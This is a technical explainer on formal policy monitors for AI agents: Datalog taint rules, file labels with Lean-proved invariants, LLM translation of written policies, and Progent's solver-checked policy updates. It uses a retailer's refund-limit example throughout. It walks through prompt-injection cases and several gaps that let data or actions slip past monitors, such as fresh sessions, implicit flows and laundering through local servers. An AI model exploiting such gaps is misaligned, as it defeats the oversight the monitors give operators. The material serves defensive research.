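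Rules that look for responses have a different weakness. AWS's rule for single-use approvals allows a transfer if no transfer has been completed since the last approval. As written, it would apparently allow two transfers sent at the same moment, since neither has a response yet. The budget rule avoids this because it counts requests.

The history is also limited to one session, and no condition can look back further than 24 hours. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and each new session starts with a total of zero, so AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller. If the retailer opens a new session for each conversation, a customer who writes again about the same kettle could get a second $140 within minutes. A lifetime total per order has to come from the order database or the payment service. The rule can then compare the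 new amount with that total.

Counting has a similar trap. A rule that requires two approvals counts two approval events, and one person could have produced both.

### Rules about what influenced an action

The order of events doesn't always show where a leak might come from. Suppose one of the retailer's agents reads a customer's file while another emails a supplier. A log may list the file read just before the email, even though the second agent never received anything from the first. A rule based on that order would block the email unnecessarily.

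Palumbo and colleagues organise FORGE's record of a run as a graph of which events may have influenced which. The graph links each participant's own events in order, a message to whatever its recipient does after receiving it, and a tool call to its result and everything that uses the result. If a chain of these links leads from one event to another, the first may have influenced the second. Events with no chain between them count as unrelated, regardless of when they occurred.

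The rules are in Datalog, a language that computer scientists originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right, and the conclusion holds if all the conditions do. The central example is a rule against sending data out of the company when an attacker may have influenced the message:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
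```

The monitor denies action `a` if it sends something to an outsider, untrusted input influenced it and secret data influenced it. Two more rules define what "influenced" means for untrusted input:

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
```

The second definition refers to itself, so the mark passes along a chain of any length. `HasSecret` is defined the same way, starting from sensitive input.

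In Palumbo and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document. The agent requests and receives the document (event v3), which contains a hidden instruction from an attacker. It then requests and receives an internal file (event v5) and tries to email an outsider (event v6). The monitor starts with five facts: v6 is an external send, v3 is untrusted, v5 is sensitive, and v6 depends on both v3 and v5. It derives that v3 is tainted, and that v6 is tainted because it depends on v3. It derives in the same way that v6 carries a secret from v5. All three conditions for `Deny(v6)` now hold, so the monitor blocks the email.

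The retailer couldn't use this rule unchanged. Its agent reads a customer's message, which is untrusted, then reads the order, which is private, and then emails someone outside the company. The rule would block every reply. What the retailer wants to prevent is data about one customer reaching anyone else:

```
HasDataOf(x, c) :- CustomerRecord(x, c).
HasDataOf(x, c) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasDataOf(y, c).
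Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasDataOf(a, c), not SentTo(a, c).
```

The last line denies an email that may carry data about customer `c` if `c` isn't the recipient. Once an agent has two customers' records in one context, FORGE counts both records as influences on whatever the agent writes, and the rule blocks emails to both customers. The retailer should therefore start a fresh context for each customer.

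Datalog is less powerful than a general programming language, which is an advantage here because evaluation on a finite set of facts always ends and gives one result. To keep the result unique when rules contain "not", FORGE requires stratified negation, which means that no fact may depend on its own absence, even indirectly through other rules.

Anyone writing these rules also has to consider what happens when a fact is missing, because Datalog treats whatever it can't derive as false. If a rule denies protected calls that lack an approval, and the record of the approval gets lost, the monitor refuses a legitimate call. If the mark on a sensitive file gets lost, the monitor lets the file out. The first error is an annoyance that someone will report, and the second may go unnoticed. (Whether the facts can be trusted is a question about the monitor's inputs, and better rules don't answer it.)

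### Labels that travel with files

FORGE can look back through the graph whenever the agent proposes an action. *Tether* instead keeps a current label for every file and updates it after each step. The labels are ordered, here with Public below Sensitive (Public ⊑ Sensitive). Combined data gets the lowest label that is at least as high as the label of each source, so a mixture of public and sensitive data is Sensitive.

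The earlier example, in which a company's agent overwrites a status report with the confidential server inventory, shows how this works. The inventory, `data/servers.csv`, starts as Sensitive, and every other file starts as Public. A simplified rule allows an upload if the file's label is Public and denies it otherwise, and any action that no rule covers goes through. The agent then runs three commands:

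| Command | Action that *Tether* infers | Verdict | Label of `report.txt` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Upload from `report.txt` | Allow: the label is Public | Public |
| 2. Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Copy from `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Allow: no rule covers copying | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Upload from `report.txt` | Deny: the label is Sensitive | Sensitive |

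The first and third commands are identical. A monitor that checks only the command must treat both the same way, so it either blocks the harmless report or lets the inventory leave the machine. *Tether* also checks the label, which the copy has changed. The copy itself is harmless because nothing has left the machine, and the agent may need a local copy for its work.

If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, each copy passes the label on, and the upload still fails. The same rule covers a chain of copies of any length. A rule over a log of past events would need one condition for each copy, and AWS allows only three temporal operators per policy. However, AWS's language can count and add, so the retailer's total per order would be easy to write in it. *Tether*'s language cannot express that total, and *Tether* lists counts and rate limits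 as future work.

Labels can also go down. When the agent copies a public template over the report, the report takes the template's label, combined with a label for the report's folder, because the old contents are gone. Writing to a file instead combines the file's old label with that of the agent's context, presumably because a write may leave some of the old contents in place.

The agent's context needs a label because the agent can remember what it reads. If the agent displays the inventory on its terminal, the context becomes Sensitive, and the agent could then type the server names into a new message. To prevent this, a fuller version of the upload rule checks both the file's label and the context's. The company wanted the agent to be able to read the inventory for local checks and also upload harmless reports, but under this rule, once the agent has displayed the inventory, it can't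 upload even a clean report to GitHub for the rest of the run. The usual remedy is declassification, an authorised step that lowers a label. *Tether* doesn't include it because the policy in its experiments didn't need it, but describes it as easy to add.

Labels still don't provide non-interference, as the *Tether* paper acknowledges. A label changes only when an action occurs, so it misses information revealed by an action not occurring. Suppose a script reads the inventory and overwrites `flag.txt` only if a certain server is listed. If the server is listed, `flag.txt` becomes Sensitive and the agent can't upload it. If it isn't, the script writes nothing, `flag.txt` stays Public, and the upload goes through. Anyone who knows the script and receives the unchanged file learns that the server isn't in the inventory.

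A label can have several parts. *Tether*'s policy also labels data as Trusted or Untrusted, so a rule can stop the agent from overwriting a protected file with one from the internet.

### Combining rules

A real policy contains many rules, and several may apply to one action. *Tether*, FORGE and AWS's gateway all use deny-overrides, which means the monitor refuses an action if any applicable rule denies it. If at least one rule allows the action and none denies it, the action goes ahead. If no rule applies, the monitor follows a preset default.

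Deny-overrides suits safety properties. Schneider shows that refusing additional runs never breaks a safety property, and that several monitors used together enforce all their rules. The retailer's security and finance teams can therefore write separate rules without coordinating every exception, although the combined rules may refuse more than either team wanted.

The default matters most when something new appears. Suppose the retailer gives its agent a tool for issuing store credit and nobody writes a rule for it. If the default is to allow, the agent can issue $5,000 in credit. If the default is to deny, the tool won't work until someone permits it, and people will quickly notice. AWS denies by default, and FORGE leaves the choice to whoever deploys it. The policy in *Tether*'s experiments allows by default. This is less risky than it would be for the retailer because *Tether* translates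 every command into one of eleven kinds of action, so the rule writers could consider each kind.

The default also determines what a new rule can do. If the default is to deny, a new rule may permit something the monitor previously refused. If the default is to allow, a new *Tether* rule can only turn permissions into refusals, but those refusals can change later verdicts in the run. For example, if the company adds a rule against copying the inventory, the monitor refuses the second command in the example. The report then stays Public, so the monitor allows the third command, which it refused without the new rule. This is correct because the report no longer contains the inventory.

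Kaptein and colleagues instead have each rule give a probability π that the action is a violation. The combined score is one minus the product of all the values (1 − π). If every rule gives only 0 or 1, a single 1 makes the score 1, as in deny-overrides. With values in between, the score also depends on the number of rules. It can't exceed 1, and Kaptein and colleagues write that it doesn't grow artificially as policies are added. But overlapping rules can inflate it, because the formula treats all rules as independent. Ten rules that each give 10% produce a score of 65%, even if all ten respond to the same sensitive file.

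Large organisations often need some rules that individual teams can't weaken. *Tether* provides a keyword, `require`, for including another policy whose refusals are final. Let Π be a team's complete policy, Π_local its own rules together with their default, and Π_req the required policy:

Π allows an action ⇔ Π_local allows it and Π_req allows it

If the security team's policy forbids uploading secret files, a project team can include that policy with the keyword `require` and add a rule that allows uploads to its own test server. Secret files still can't go there. A second keyword, `grant`, adds permissions from another policy, but these apply only where none of the team's own rules covers the action. A Lean proof shows that a required refusal holds whatever local rules, defaults or grants the team adds, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The proof doesn't apply if someone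 deletes the `require` line, so the company also has to control who may edit the file.

In FORGE's language, deny-overrides gives less protection than it seems to. Consider a rule that denies a protected call if there is no approval:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

Someone could add a rule that counts every call from the night shift as approved. The monitor would then let those calls through, even though the new rule doesn't contain `Deny` or `Allow` and the denial rule is unchanged. The monitor would never derive a refusal for those calls, so no rule would have to override one. A company that writes exceptions with "not" therefore has to guard the definition of an approval as carefully as the prohibition.

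## Checking that the rule says what was meant

The retailer's finance team asks for "no more than $200 without approval". A developer has the monitor check each call to the refund tool and require an approval if the amount is above $200. A customer who bought three $150 coffee machines in one order then reports them broken one at a time. Each $150 refund passes the check, so the agent refunds $450 on the order without anyone approving it.

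The monitor applied the rule exactly as the developer wrote it, but the finance team meant a limit per order, not per refund. The corrected rule compares totals:

```
forbid refund(order, amount)
when refunded(order) + amount > limit(order)
```

Here `refunded(order)` is the total the payment service has paid out in refunds on the order, plus any refunds still in progress. `limit(order)` is $200 unless a supervisor has approved a higher total for that order.

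| Request | Check on each call | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| First $150 | 150 ≤ 200: allow | 0 + 150 ≤ 200: allow |
| Second $150 | 150 ≤ 200: allow | 150 + 150 > 200: refuse |
| Third $150 | 150 ≤ 200: allow | 150 + 150 > 200: refuse |

If a supervisor approves a total of $300, the second refund goes through and the third still doesn't. The approval applies only to one order and one total, so the agent can't reuse it elsewhere.

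The finance team's sentence leaves other questions open, such as whether store credit counts and whether a customer with two orders gets two limits. No tool can answer these, though some tools can help the developer notice them.

### Agreement on every reachable decision

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion for when a formal rule is a correct version of a sentence. Let *N* be the sentence and *P* the rule. They must agree on whether to authorise each action in every state that the deployment can reach:

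for every reachable state *s* and action *a*: *N* permits *a* in *s* ⇔ *P* allows *a* in *s*

The paper calls this mutual entailment. The check on each call fails because it allows a second $150 refund that the finance team's sentence forbids. A rule that refused all refunds would fail in the other direction, because it would block refunds that the sentence allows.

The word "reachable" makes correctness depend on the deployment as well as the text. If the payment service accepted only one refund per order, no order could receive a second $150 refund, and the check on each call would be correct. The check would become incorrect once the service began accepting partial refunds, even though nobody had changed the rule.

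People can at least work out what a dollar limit permits in a given state, but "Do not share sensitive data" is much harder to interpret. A customer's address is harmless in a message to the courier and sensitive in a message to another customer. Whether cancelling an order is "harmful" depends on what the customer wants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the meaning of such words depends on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express. The range of possible actions is also open-ended, since an agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody listed.

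Rule writers usually replace the word with a list, which the paper calls grounding. The criterion then makes sense only relative to that list, which can be wrong. The default policy in *Tether* assigns labels by file name. It labels `.aws/credentials`, which holds keys to a cloud account, as Secret and a shell's command history as Sensitive, but it labels `/etc/shadow`, where Linux stores password hashes, as only Internal. With the default host lists, the policy allows uploads of Internal data to any outside server, so an agent with permission to read `/etc/shadow` could apparently upload it. A company can raise the file's label once someone notices the problem.

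Even with a fixed list, any program that judges whether a sentence and a rule agree will sometimes be wrong, because the sentence is still in ordinary language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves open whether restricting how people write the sentence could make such a program reliable enough. It also calls for translation methods with a bound on the remaining disagreement, which would be more useful to a verifier than a translator that is only good on average.

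### Translating a sentence into a rule

Many companies have pages of written policy and nobody who can write Cedar or Datalog. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, have a language model do the translation and surround it with checks. For the refund limit, their method would work roughly as follows:

1. A program reads the tool definitions and produces a schema, which lists the available actions and the type of each argument. The schema would record that the refund tool takes an order and an amount.
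2. A language model receives the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and it proposes Cedar rules.
3. A "hard critic", made of ordinary software, checks the syntax, compares the rules with the schema, and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. It would reject a rule about a misspelled `ammount`.
4. A "soft critic", made of further language model calls, judges whether the rules match the written policy.
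5. Any objections go back to the model, which tries again.

The hard critic would accept the faulty refund check because it is well-formed and contradicts nothing. Only the soft critic could catch the error, but it might interpret the sentence the same way the developer did. Even a correct Cedar rule would need the refunded total from elsewhere.

Mondl and colleagues tested the method on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written one with 88 rules and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated the full policy and replayed recorded runs through the translated rules. Across three versions of the agent's tools, the rules blocked all 99 adversarial runs that tried to change a record. They also blocked 253 of 259 such runs on the benchmark's ordinary tasks.

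Mondl and colleagues present the high block rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-written ones. That may be true, but a block rate doesn't measure how accurately the rules translate the policy, since a rule that refused every change to a record would score 100%. They also didn't measure whether agents could still do their work. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate who the patient is and to obtain confirmation before a change. The recorded agents may have skipped these steps because the original tasks didn't ask for them. In that case, the refusals were correct, but they provide little evidence about the other rules. Of the 29 rules that refused anything, only 15 came from the written policy, and the other 14 came from existing tool code that another model had transcribed.

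*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a conversation with the user and a formal proof. A language model turns the request into a Python function that allows or denies an action, and separately into a list of constraints on that function. The system then looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. For the retailer, it should ask whether the $200 applies to each refund or each order. If no user is available, the system picks the interpretation that seems most plausible and records it as an assumption.

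Next, a model writes test cases, and the system revises the function until it passes them or runs out of attempts. Finally, Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove a statement of this form:

{ *C*_pre } *p* { *C*_post }

The proof must show that if the precondition *C*_pre holds when the function *p* starts, then *p* finishes and the postcondition *C*_post holds. For the retailer, the precondition could be that all amounts are positive, and the postcondition could be that *p* returns "allow" exactly when the refunded total plus the new amount is within the limit. The postcondition needs "exactly when" because a function that refuses everything would satisfy "only when". If the proof fails, the verifier's error goes back to the model.

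The proof can miss a misreading of the request because a model writes both the function and the constraints from it. If the model takes the limit to be per refund in both places, the proof succeeds and the agent still pays out $450. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the proof's value depends on the user checking the constraints by hand. The constraints may be shorter than the code, but a user who can't read code may not be able to read them either.

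They do report accuracy on two sets of access decisions. In EICU-AC, an agent answers questions from intensive-care databases and must refuse when the user's role doesn't permit access to the data. Mind2Web-SC contains web tasks with actions that some users aren't allowed to take. Precision is the share of refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of forbidden actions that the system refused.

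| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EICU-AC | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mind2Web-SC | GPT-4o | 95.1% | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| Mind2Web-SC | GPT-4.1 | 96.2% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Mind2Web-SC | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

Most of the errors were unnecessary refusals. With GPT-4.1, about one refusal in eleven was wrong. These figures don't measure the translation alone, because a language model also reads the situation at runtime and fills in the function's arguments. A wrong refusal could come from a mistranslated rule or from a misreading of the facts. The perfect score on EICU-AC is encouraging, but its policy is essentially a table of roles and permitted data, which is harder to misread than "no more than $200 without approval".

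It is also unclear how much the proof contributed. On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, the initial generated policy cut the attacks' average success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. The clarifying and testing steps brought it to zero before the formal proof step, so no successful attacks remained for the proof to prevent.

FORGE can also take rules that a language model translated from ordinary language. Palumbo and colleagues state plainly that the translation has no formal guarantee, and they describe two checks to make before anyone deploys the result. Coverage requires at least one formal rule for each written requirement. Faithfulness requires a justification in the written policy for each formal rule. They list three kinds of error, which for the refund limit might look like this:

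| Error | Example | Where it should show up |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted clause | The rule caps refunds at $200 and makes no exception for approvals | Coverage check |
| Unsupported rule | An extra rule refuses refunds after 30 days, which nobody asked for | Faithfulness check |
| Misrepresented condition | The limit applies to each call instead of each order | Faithfulness check, if the reviewer asks what the limit applies to |

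The last kind is the easiest to miss, since every sentence and every rule has a counterpart. A rule can even match its sentence word for word and still be wrong because of how one of its terms is defined. One of FORGE's airline rules denies a booking with checked bags if the customer didn't ask for any, and it contains the condition `not UserRequestedBags()`. Whether the rule works as intended depends on how the program behind `UserRequestedBags` interprets the conversation.

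Comparing decisions is a more direct test of any translation. The retailer could write down twenty or thirty situations, have the finance team decide each one, and run the formal rule on the same list. The useful cases are near the boundaries, such as a refund of exactly $200, a second refund on the same order, or an approval that belongs to a different order. Passing this test would not prove that the rule meets the agreement criterion in every situation, but the test would have caught the split refund in a few minutes.

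### Questions about the finished rule

Once a rule is in a formal language, software can analyse it without running the agent. For Datalog policies, Palumbo and colleagues suggest looking for contradictions between allow and deny rules, redundant rules, and the conditions under which the monitor would block a given action. They note that such analyses can't always give a definite answer when the rules are fully recursive.

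A redundant rule doesn't harm enforcement, but it is often a sign of a mistake. Suppose the retailer's policy has one rule that denies refunds above $200 without approval and another that does the same above $500. The second rule has no effect. Its author may have meant to require two approvals for refunds above $500, or to deny them even with approval.

A solver can answer more specific questions. This is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, and either finds some or proves that none exist. *Tether* notes that Cedar has an analysis of this kind, and that NVIDIA's OpenShell uses the solver Z3 to check whether one policy permits only what another permits. For the faulty refund check, the developer might ask for a request that satisfies:

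allowed(amount) ∧ amount > 200 ∧ no approval

The solver would report that no such request exists. This is correct, and it would probably reassure the developer, but the question contains the same misreading as the rule. Someone who remembered earlier refunds would ask about a different formula:

allowed(amount) ∧ refunded + amount > 200 ∧ no approval

Now that the query mentions the total, the solver can return refunded = 150 and amount = 150, which is the split refund.

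Cedar's analysis and OpenShell's both concern single actions. In the second query, the solver treats `refunded` as a number that could have any value. It can't establish that `refunded` starts at zero or that each refund raises it. A claim about what can happen over a whole run needs a different kind of proof.

### Proofs about runs of any length

No one can test every run, because runs have no maximum length. Induction can instead prove that a property holds after any number of steps, by showing that it holds at the start and that no permitted step can break it.

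Leaving approvals aside, we can prove by induction that the corrected rule keeps the agent from refunding more than $200 on an order. The total refunded, *t*, starts at 0. If *t* ≤ 200 after some number of steps, the rule allows another refund only if *t* + amount ≤ 200. That sum becomes the new total, so the total stays within the limit. The same proof does not work for the check on each call, because *t* ≤ 200 and amount ≤ 200 imply only that the new total is at most 400.

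*Tether* applies this method to a realistic policy. Of the policy's 24 rules, seven protect secrets and trusted files on the machine, six cover system files, ten cover network traffic and one covers administrator rights. Few people could read all 24, with their lists and exceptions, and be confident about every combination, so the researchers wrote down seven invariants, properties that should hold throughout every run, and proved them in Lean.

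A query to the verifier has three parts: the policy Π, a starting state *S*₀ and a description of a bad state. The claim is that no sequence of actions *ā*, however long, leads from the start to a bad state:

Safe = for all *ā*: ¬bad( exec_Π(*S*₀, *ā*) )

The state contains the label of every file and server, the label of the agent's context, and whether the agent has administrator rights. Confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. In simplified form, one query reads:

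```
assume: context label is at most Sensitive
bad:    context label is above Sensitive
```

The `assume` line makes the claim cover every starting state that meets the condition. The induction goes through the eleven kinds of action in *Tether*'s model. Nine, including copying, writing and uploading, don't change the context's label. The other two, reading a file and receiving data from a server, combine the context's label with the label of what the agent reads, and the policy allows them only if the source is at most Sensitive. Combining two labels that are at most Sensitive gives a label that is also at most Sensitive, so no permitted action can take the context above Sensitive.

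This claim is only about labels, and it would be of little use if secret data could lose its label. The invariant therefore also requires that nothing that was in a Secret file at the start ever enters the agent's context. Proving this requires showing that secret data keeps its label, for instance that a copy of a Secret file is also Secret.

If the policy is wrong, a short run can show it. Suppose its author had forbidden reads from a list of secret paths instead of checking labels. A counterexample would then look like this:

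| Step | Action | Verdict | Label of `notes.txt` | Label of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Public | Public |
| 1 | Copy `.aws/credentials` to `notes.txt` | Allow: the agent reads nothing into its context | Secret | Public |
| 2 | Read `notes.txt` | Allow: the path isn't on the list | Secret | Secret |

The context is now above Sensitive, which is the bad state. A proof by induction would also fail at the reading step, because the path list puts no bound on the file's label. The author can see what went wrong and which rule to repair. The monitor blocks step 2 under the rule that *Tether* actually uses.

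The researchers proved these seven invariants for the full policy:

| Invariant | What holds on every permitted run |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the context starts at Sensitive or below, Secret data never enters it |
| No tainted escalation | After the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it can't gain further rights |
| System integrity | The agent can't change, create or delete protected system files, apart from listed exemptions |
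| No tainted protected edits | After the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, the exemptions no longer apply, except for cache files |
| No exfiltration | Secret data reaches only local hosts, and Sensitive data only local hosts and the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | The agent can't send data to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | The agent can't exchange data with a host that is neither local, nor one of the application's services, nor declared for the task |

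The invariants were also useful while the policy was changing. The team checked each revision the language model proposed against both the invariants and the recorded runs. A revision that fixed a false alarm by allowing secrets to leak would have failed the proof. For comparison, *Tether* mentions that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years of refinement.

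An invariant is also a formal statement, so someone has to check it against what people wanted. By default, the list of blocked hosts is empty and every host counts as declared, so the last two invariants restrict nothing until someone fills in the lists. "No exfiltration" doesn't cover Internal data, so it holds even if the agent uploads the password file.

A subtler gap is that the policy allows uploads of Secret files to local servers, and in *Tether*'s model an upload doesn't change the label of the server that receives it. If a local server stores such a file and returns it on request, the agent appears to receive it under the server's label, which may be Public, and could then send it anywhere. The proof presumably succeeds because its definition of a flow doesn't cover data that enters a server and comes out again. Labelling the server Secret would prevent this, since the agent could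 no longer receive its data into the context.

A language model wrote the proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow, so a false step only wastes computing time. Lean can also check that the actions proposed in a counterexample lead to the bad state. If the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the question stays open.

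No such kernel exists for checking the translation, because the original rule is in English. If a model mistranslates the refund limit, nothing will reject the result, but the proof kernel will reject a bad proof about the translated rule. A verifier can therefore accept *Tether*'s proofs without trusting the model or reading its reasoning, but must trust the kernel, confirm that the proof introduces no unproved assumptions (Lean permits them), and read the statements of the seven invariants and the definitions they use. The proof and the running monitor use the same definition of the policy, so there is no second version to compare. The proofs assume faithful observation.

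## Installing or changing a rule while the agent runs

The proofs about *Tether*'s policy hold for one fixed set of rules. But the retailer will sometimes need to change its rules while agents are working, for instance by cutting the refund limit from $200 to $100 after a wave of fraud. And for some tasks, nobody can write the right rule at the start.

### Why permissions change during a task

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) takes an example from the AgentDojo benchmark. A user asks an agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the necessary channels. The details are in a message from Bob in Alice's inbox. The agent only needs permission to read that inbox, invite one person and add her to the channels Bob listed. But the system may not have her username or the list of channels until the agent reads the message, so a rule written before then would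 have to either allow invitations to anyone or block the task.

Debugging is even harder to plan for. A developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing, and the first policy lets it read the source code and run tests. The crash turns out to happen only in production, and the evidence is in a log file elsewhere on the machine. Until the agent reads that log, it can't know which files it must read or change next.

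A fixed rule can also be too strict for one task and too loose for another. Xiang and colleagues discuss a rule that allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user's request. If the user writes "please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com", the rule blocks the payment when the recipient's details are in the bill. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet, the rule allows the payment even if the agent gets the price from a web page where an attacker has planted a higher one.

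Changing permissions mid-task is dangerous because it lets Bob's message and the crash log influence what the agent may do. An attacker who can write to either could try to use it to gain permissions. Xiang and colleagues call this a "security paradox".

### Progent's check on each change

In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues have a language model propose policy changes and a solver sort them. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to particular tools, with conditions on the arguments. Like AWS's gateway, Progent uses deny-overrides and denies by default. The procedure is as follows:

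1. Before the agent starts, a model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The agent proposes a call, and the monitor checks it against the current policy. If the monitor blocks the call, the agent normally receives an error message with the reason.
3. After the call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It receives the request and the call but not the result, so text planted in that result can't influence the decision.
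4. If a change might be necessary, a model writes a new version of the policy. This time it also receives the result.
5. The solver checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one refuses.
6. If there is no such call, the new policy takes effect immediately. Otherwise, it takes effect only if an approver accepts it.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows, and let *P*′ be the proposed policy. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments *v* that satisfy:

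*P*′ allows tool(*v*) ∧ *P* refuses tool(*v*)

If no such arguments exist for any tool, then *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and the change is a narrowing. If the solver finds some, the change is an expansion, and those arguments are an example of a call that the change would newly allow. The solver may run out of time on a complicated rule, and then the safe choice is to treat the change as an expansion.

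Suppose the retailer's current rule allows refunds of up to $200 to the card that paid for the order:

| Proposed rule | Newly allowed call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100, to the original card | None | Narrowing: applies immediately |
| Up to $500, to the original card | $300 to the original card | Expansion: needs approval |
| Up to $100, to the original card or a bank account the customer names | $50 to the bank account | Expansion: needs approval |

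The third change is easy to misjudge because it lowers the limit. In their overview, Shi and colleagues describe an expansion as a change that makes the set of allowed calls strictly larger. That description would miss this case because neither the old set nor the new one contains the other. Their formal definition and algorithm correctly classify the change as an expansion.

The guarantee follows by induction. Let *P*₀ be the policy in force after the last approval, and suppose *n* changes have since applied automatically. Each one passed the check, so:

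*A*(*P*ₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ *A*(*P*₁) ⊆ *A*(*P*₀)

Every call allowed now was therefore allowed at the last approval. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. The argument doesn't depend on the model that writes the policies, so it applies even if an attacker controls every proposal. It holds only if the solver's formula matches what the monitor does and nobody can change the policy by another route.

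In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the model proposes allowing three more tools, a change that needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack handle, the model limits Slack messages to that handle. This restriction applies automatically. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model responds by proposing permission to send email, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

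The induction applies to policies that judge each call only by its arguments. When a rule limits a running total, lowering the limit can allow a call that would otherwise be refused. Suppose the agent requests a refund of $150 and then one of $90 on the same order. With a total limit of $200, the monitor allows the first and refuses the second. With a limit of $100, it refuses the first and allows the second, although the customer receives less in total. Lowering the limit shrinks the set of allowed calls for any given total already refunded, but not necessarily at each step of a run.

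### What the Progent experiments measured

Shi and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with the policies. On Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without the defence.

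In these runs, the team had the approver accept every expansion to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore provided no protection, because the set of allowed calls could grow after any step. The low rates are evidence that GPT-4o wrote sensible policies for these attacks, but the runs didn't test how well the approval step works.

On AgentDojo with updates switched off, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion was slightly safer than accepting every one. With human review the rate was 0%, but the team assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never permit money transfers to arbitrary recipients and would reject an attacker's address. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a tired employee would do.

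Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so approvals would have been rare. However, Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or a policy update. A debugging agent might need new permissions every few steps, and the benchmark can't show how many approval requests that would create or how carefully people would read them.

The results also held for other models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%, and with other models writing the policies, it stayed below 5%. The team also tried three attacks on the policy-writing model, such as adding a request to permit the necessary tools, and these raised the rate only marginally. Xiang and colleagues nevertheless consider the design vulnerable because the policy-writing model reads raw tool results. Three attacks are too few to settle whether it is, and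 the approval step would matter most against an attacker who found a better attack.

### What monotonic confinement leaves open

The guarantee does not cover the first policy. If the model misreads the request and starts with a $2,000 refund limit, every later policy can keep that limit and still pass the check. Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench occurred because the attacker's tools closely resembled legitimate tools in name and description and seemed relevant to the task. No attacks succeeded against handwritten rules.

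A mistaken approval has lasting effects because the solver compares later changes with the policy that resulted from it. If a supervisor approves refunds to a bank account without noticing that the account number came from a planted note, the agent can keep paying into that account. Xiang and colleagues propose, without reporting any tests, that a model judging such changes should receive only a structured description of the change, not the raw text behind it. For the retailer, this might be "add payee; source: customer message". This would give an attacker less room to argue, but even a file name or an email address can contain an instruction.

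Finally, a narrowing can break legitimate work. If the refund limit drops to $100 after the agent has promised a customer a $140 refund for a kettle, the agent can't keep its promise. Narrowings also pass the check without approval, so an attacker can try to cause them. Planted text might get the model to remove the refund tool from the policy. If the policy allowed Slack messages to anyone, the text might get the model to allow messages only to the attacker's handle.

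### Proving that existing workflows survive

*Agenra* addresses the problem of broken work for permissions that an agent uses up. With such permissions, even a widening can break a workflow. Suppose a customer's kettle and toaster both arrive broken, and the agent may send one replacement for each. The monitor goes through the permissions in order and uses the first one that fits. The first permission covers one toaster and the second covers one kettle. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either item:

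| Requests | Original permissions | After the widening |
|---|---|---|
| Toaster, then kettle | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| Kettle, then toaster | Both allowed | Toaster refused |
| Kettle, then another kettle | Second kettle refused | Both allowed |

In the second row, the kettle now uses up the first permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover a toaster. A test that requested the toaster first would miss the problem. A cleverer monitor could handle this case, but no monitor can always choose correctly, because the right choice can depend on requests the agent hasn't made yet.

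*Agenra* therefore compares whole workflows, meaning finite sequences of calls together with their results. Let *W*(*P*) be the set of workflows that the monitor allows from start to finish under policy *P*. A change preserves existing work if:

*W*(*P*) ⊆ *W*(*P*′)

This is the reverse of Progent's condition, under which nothing new may appear. Here nothing old may disappear.

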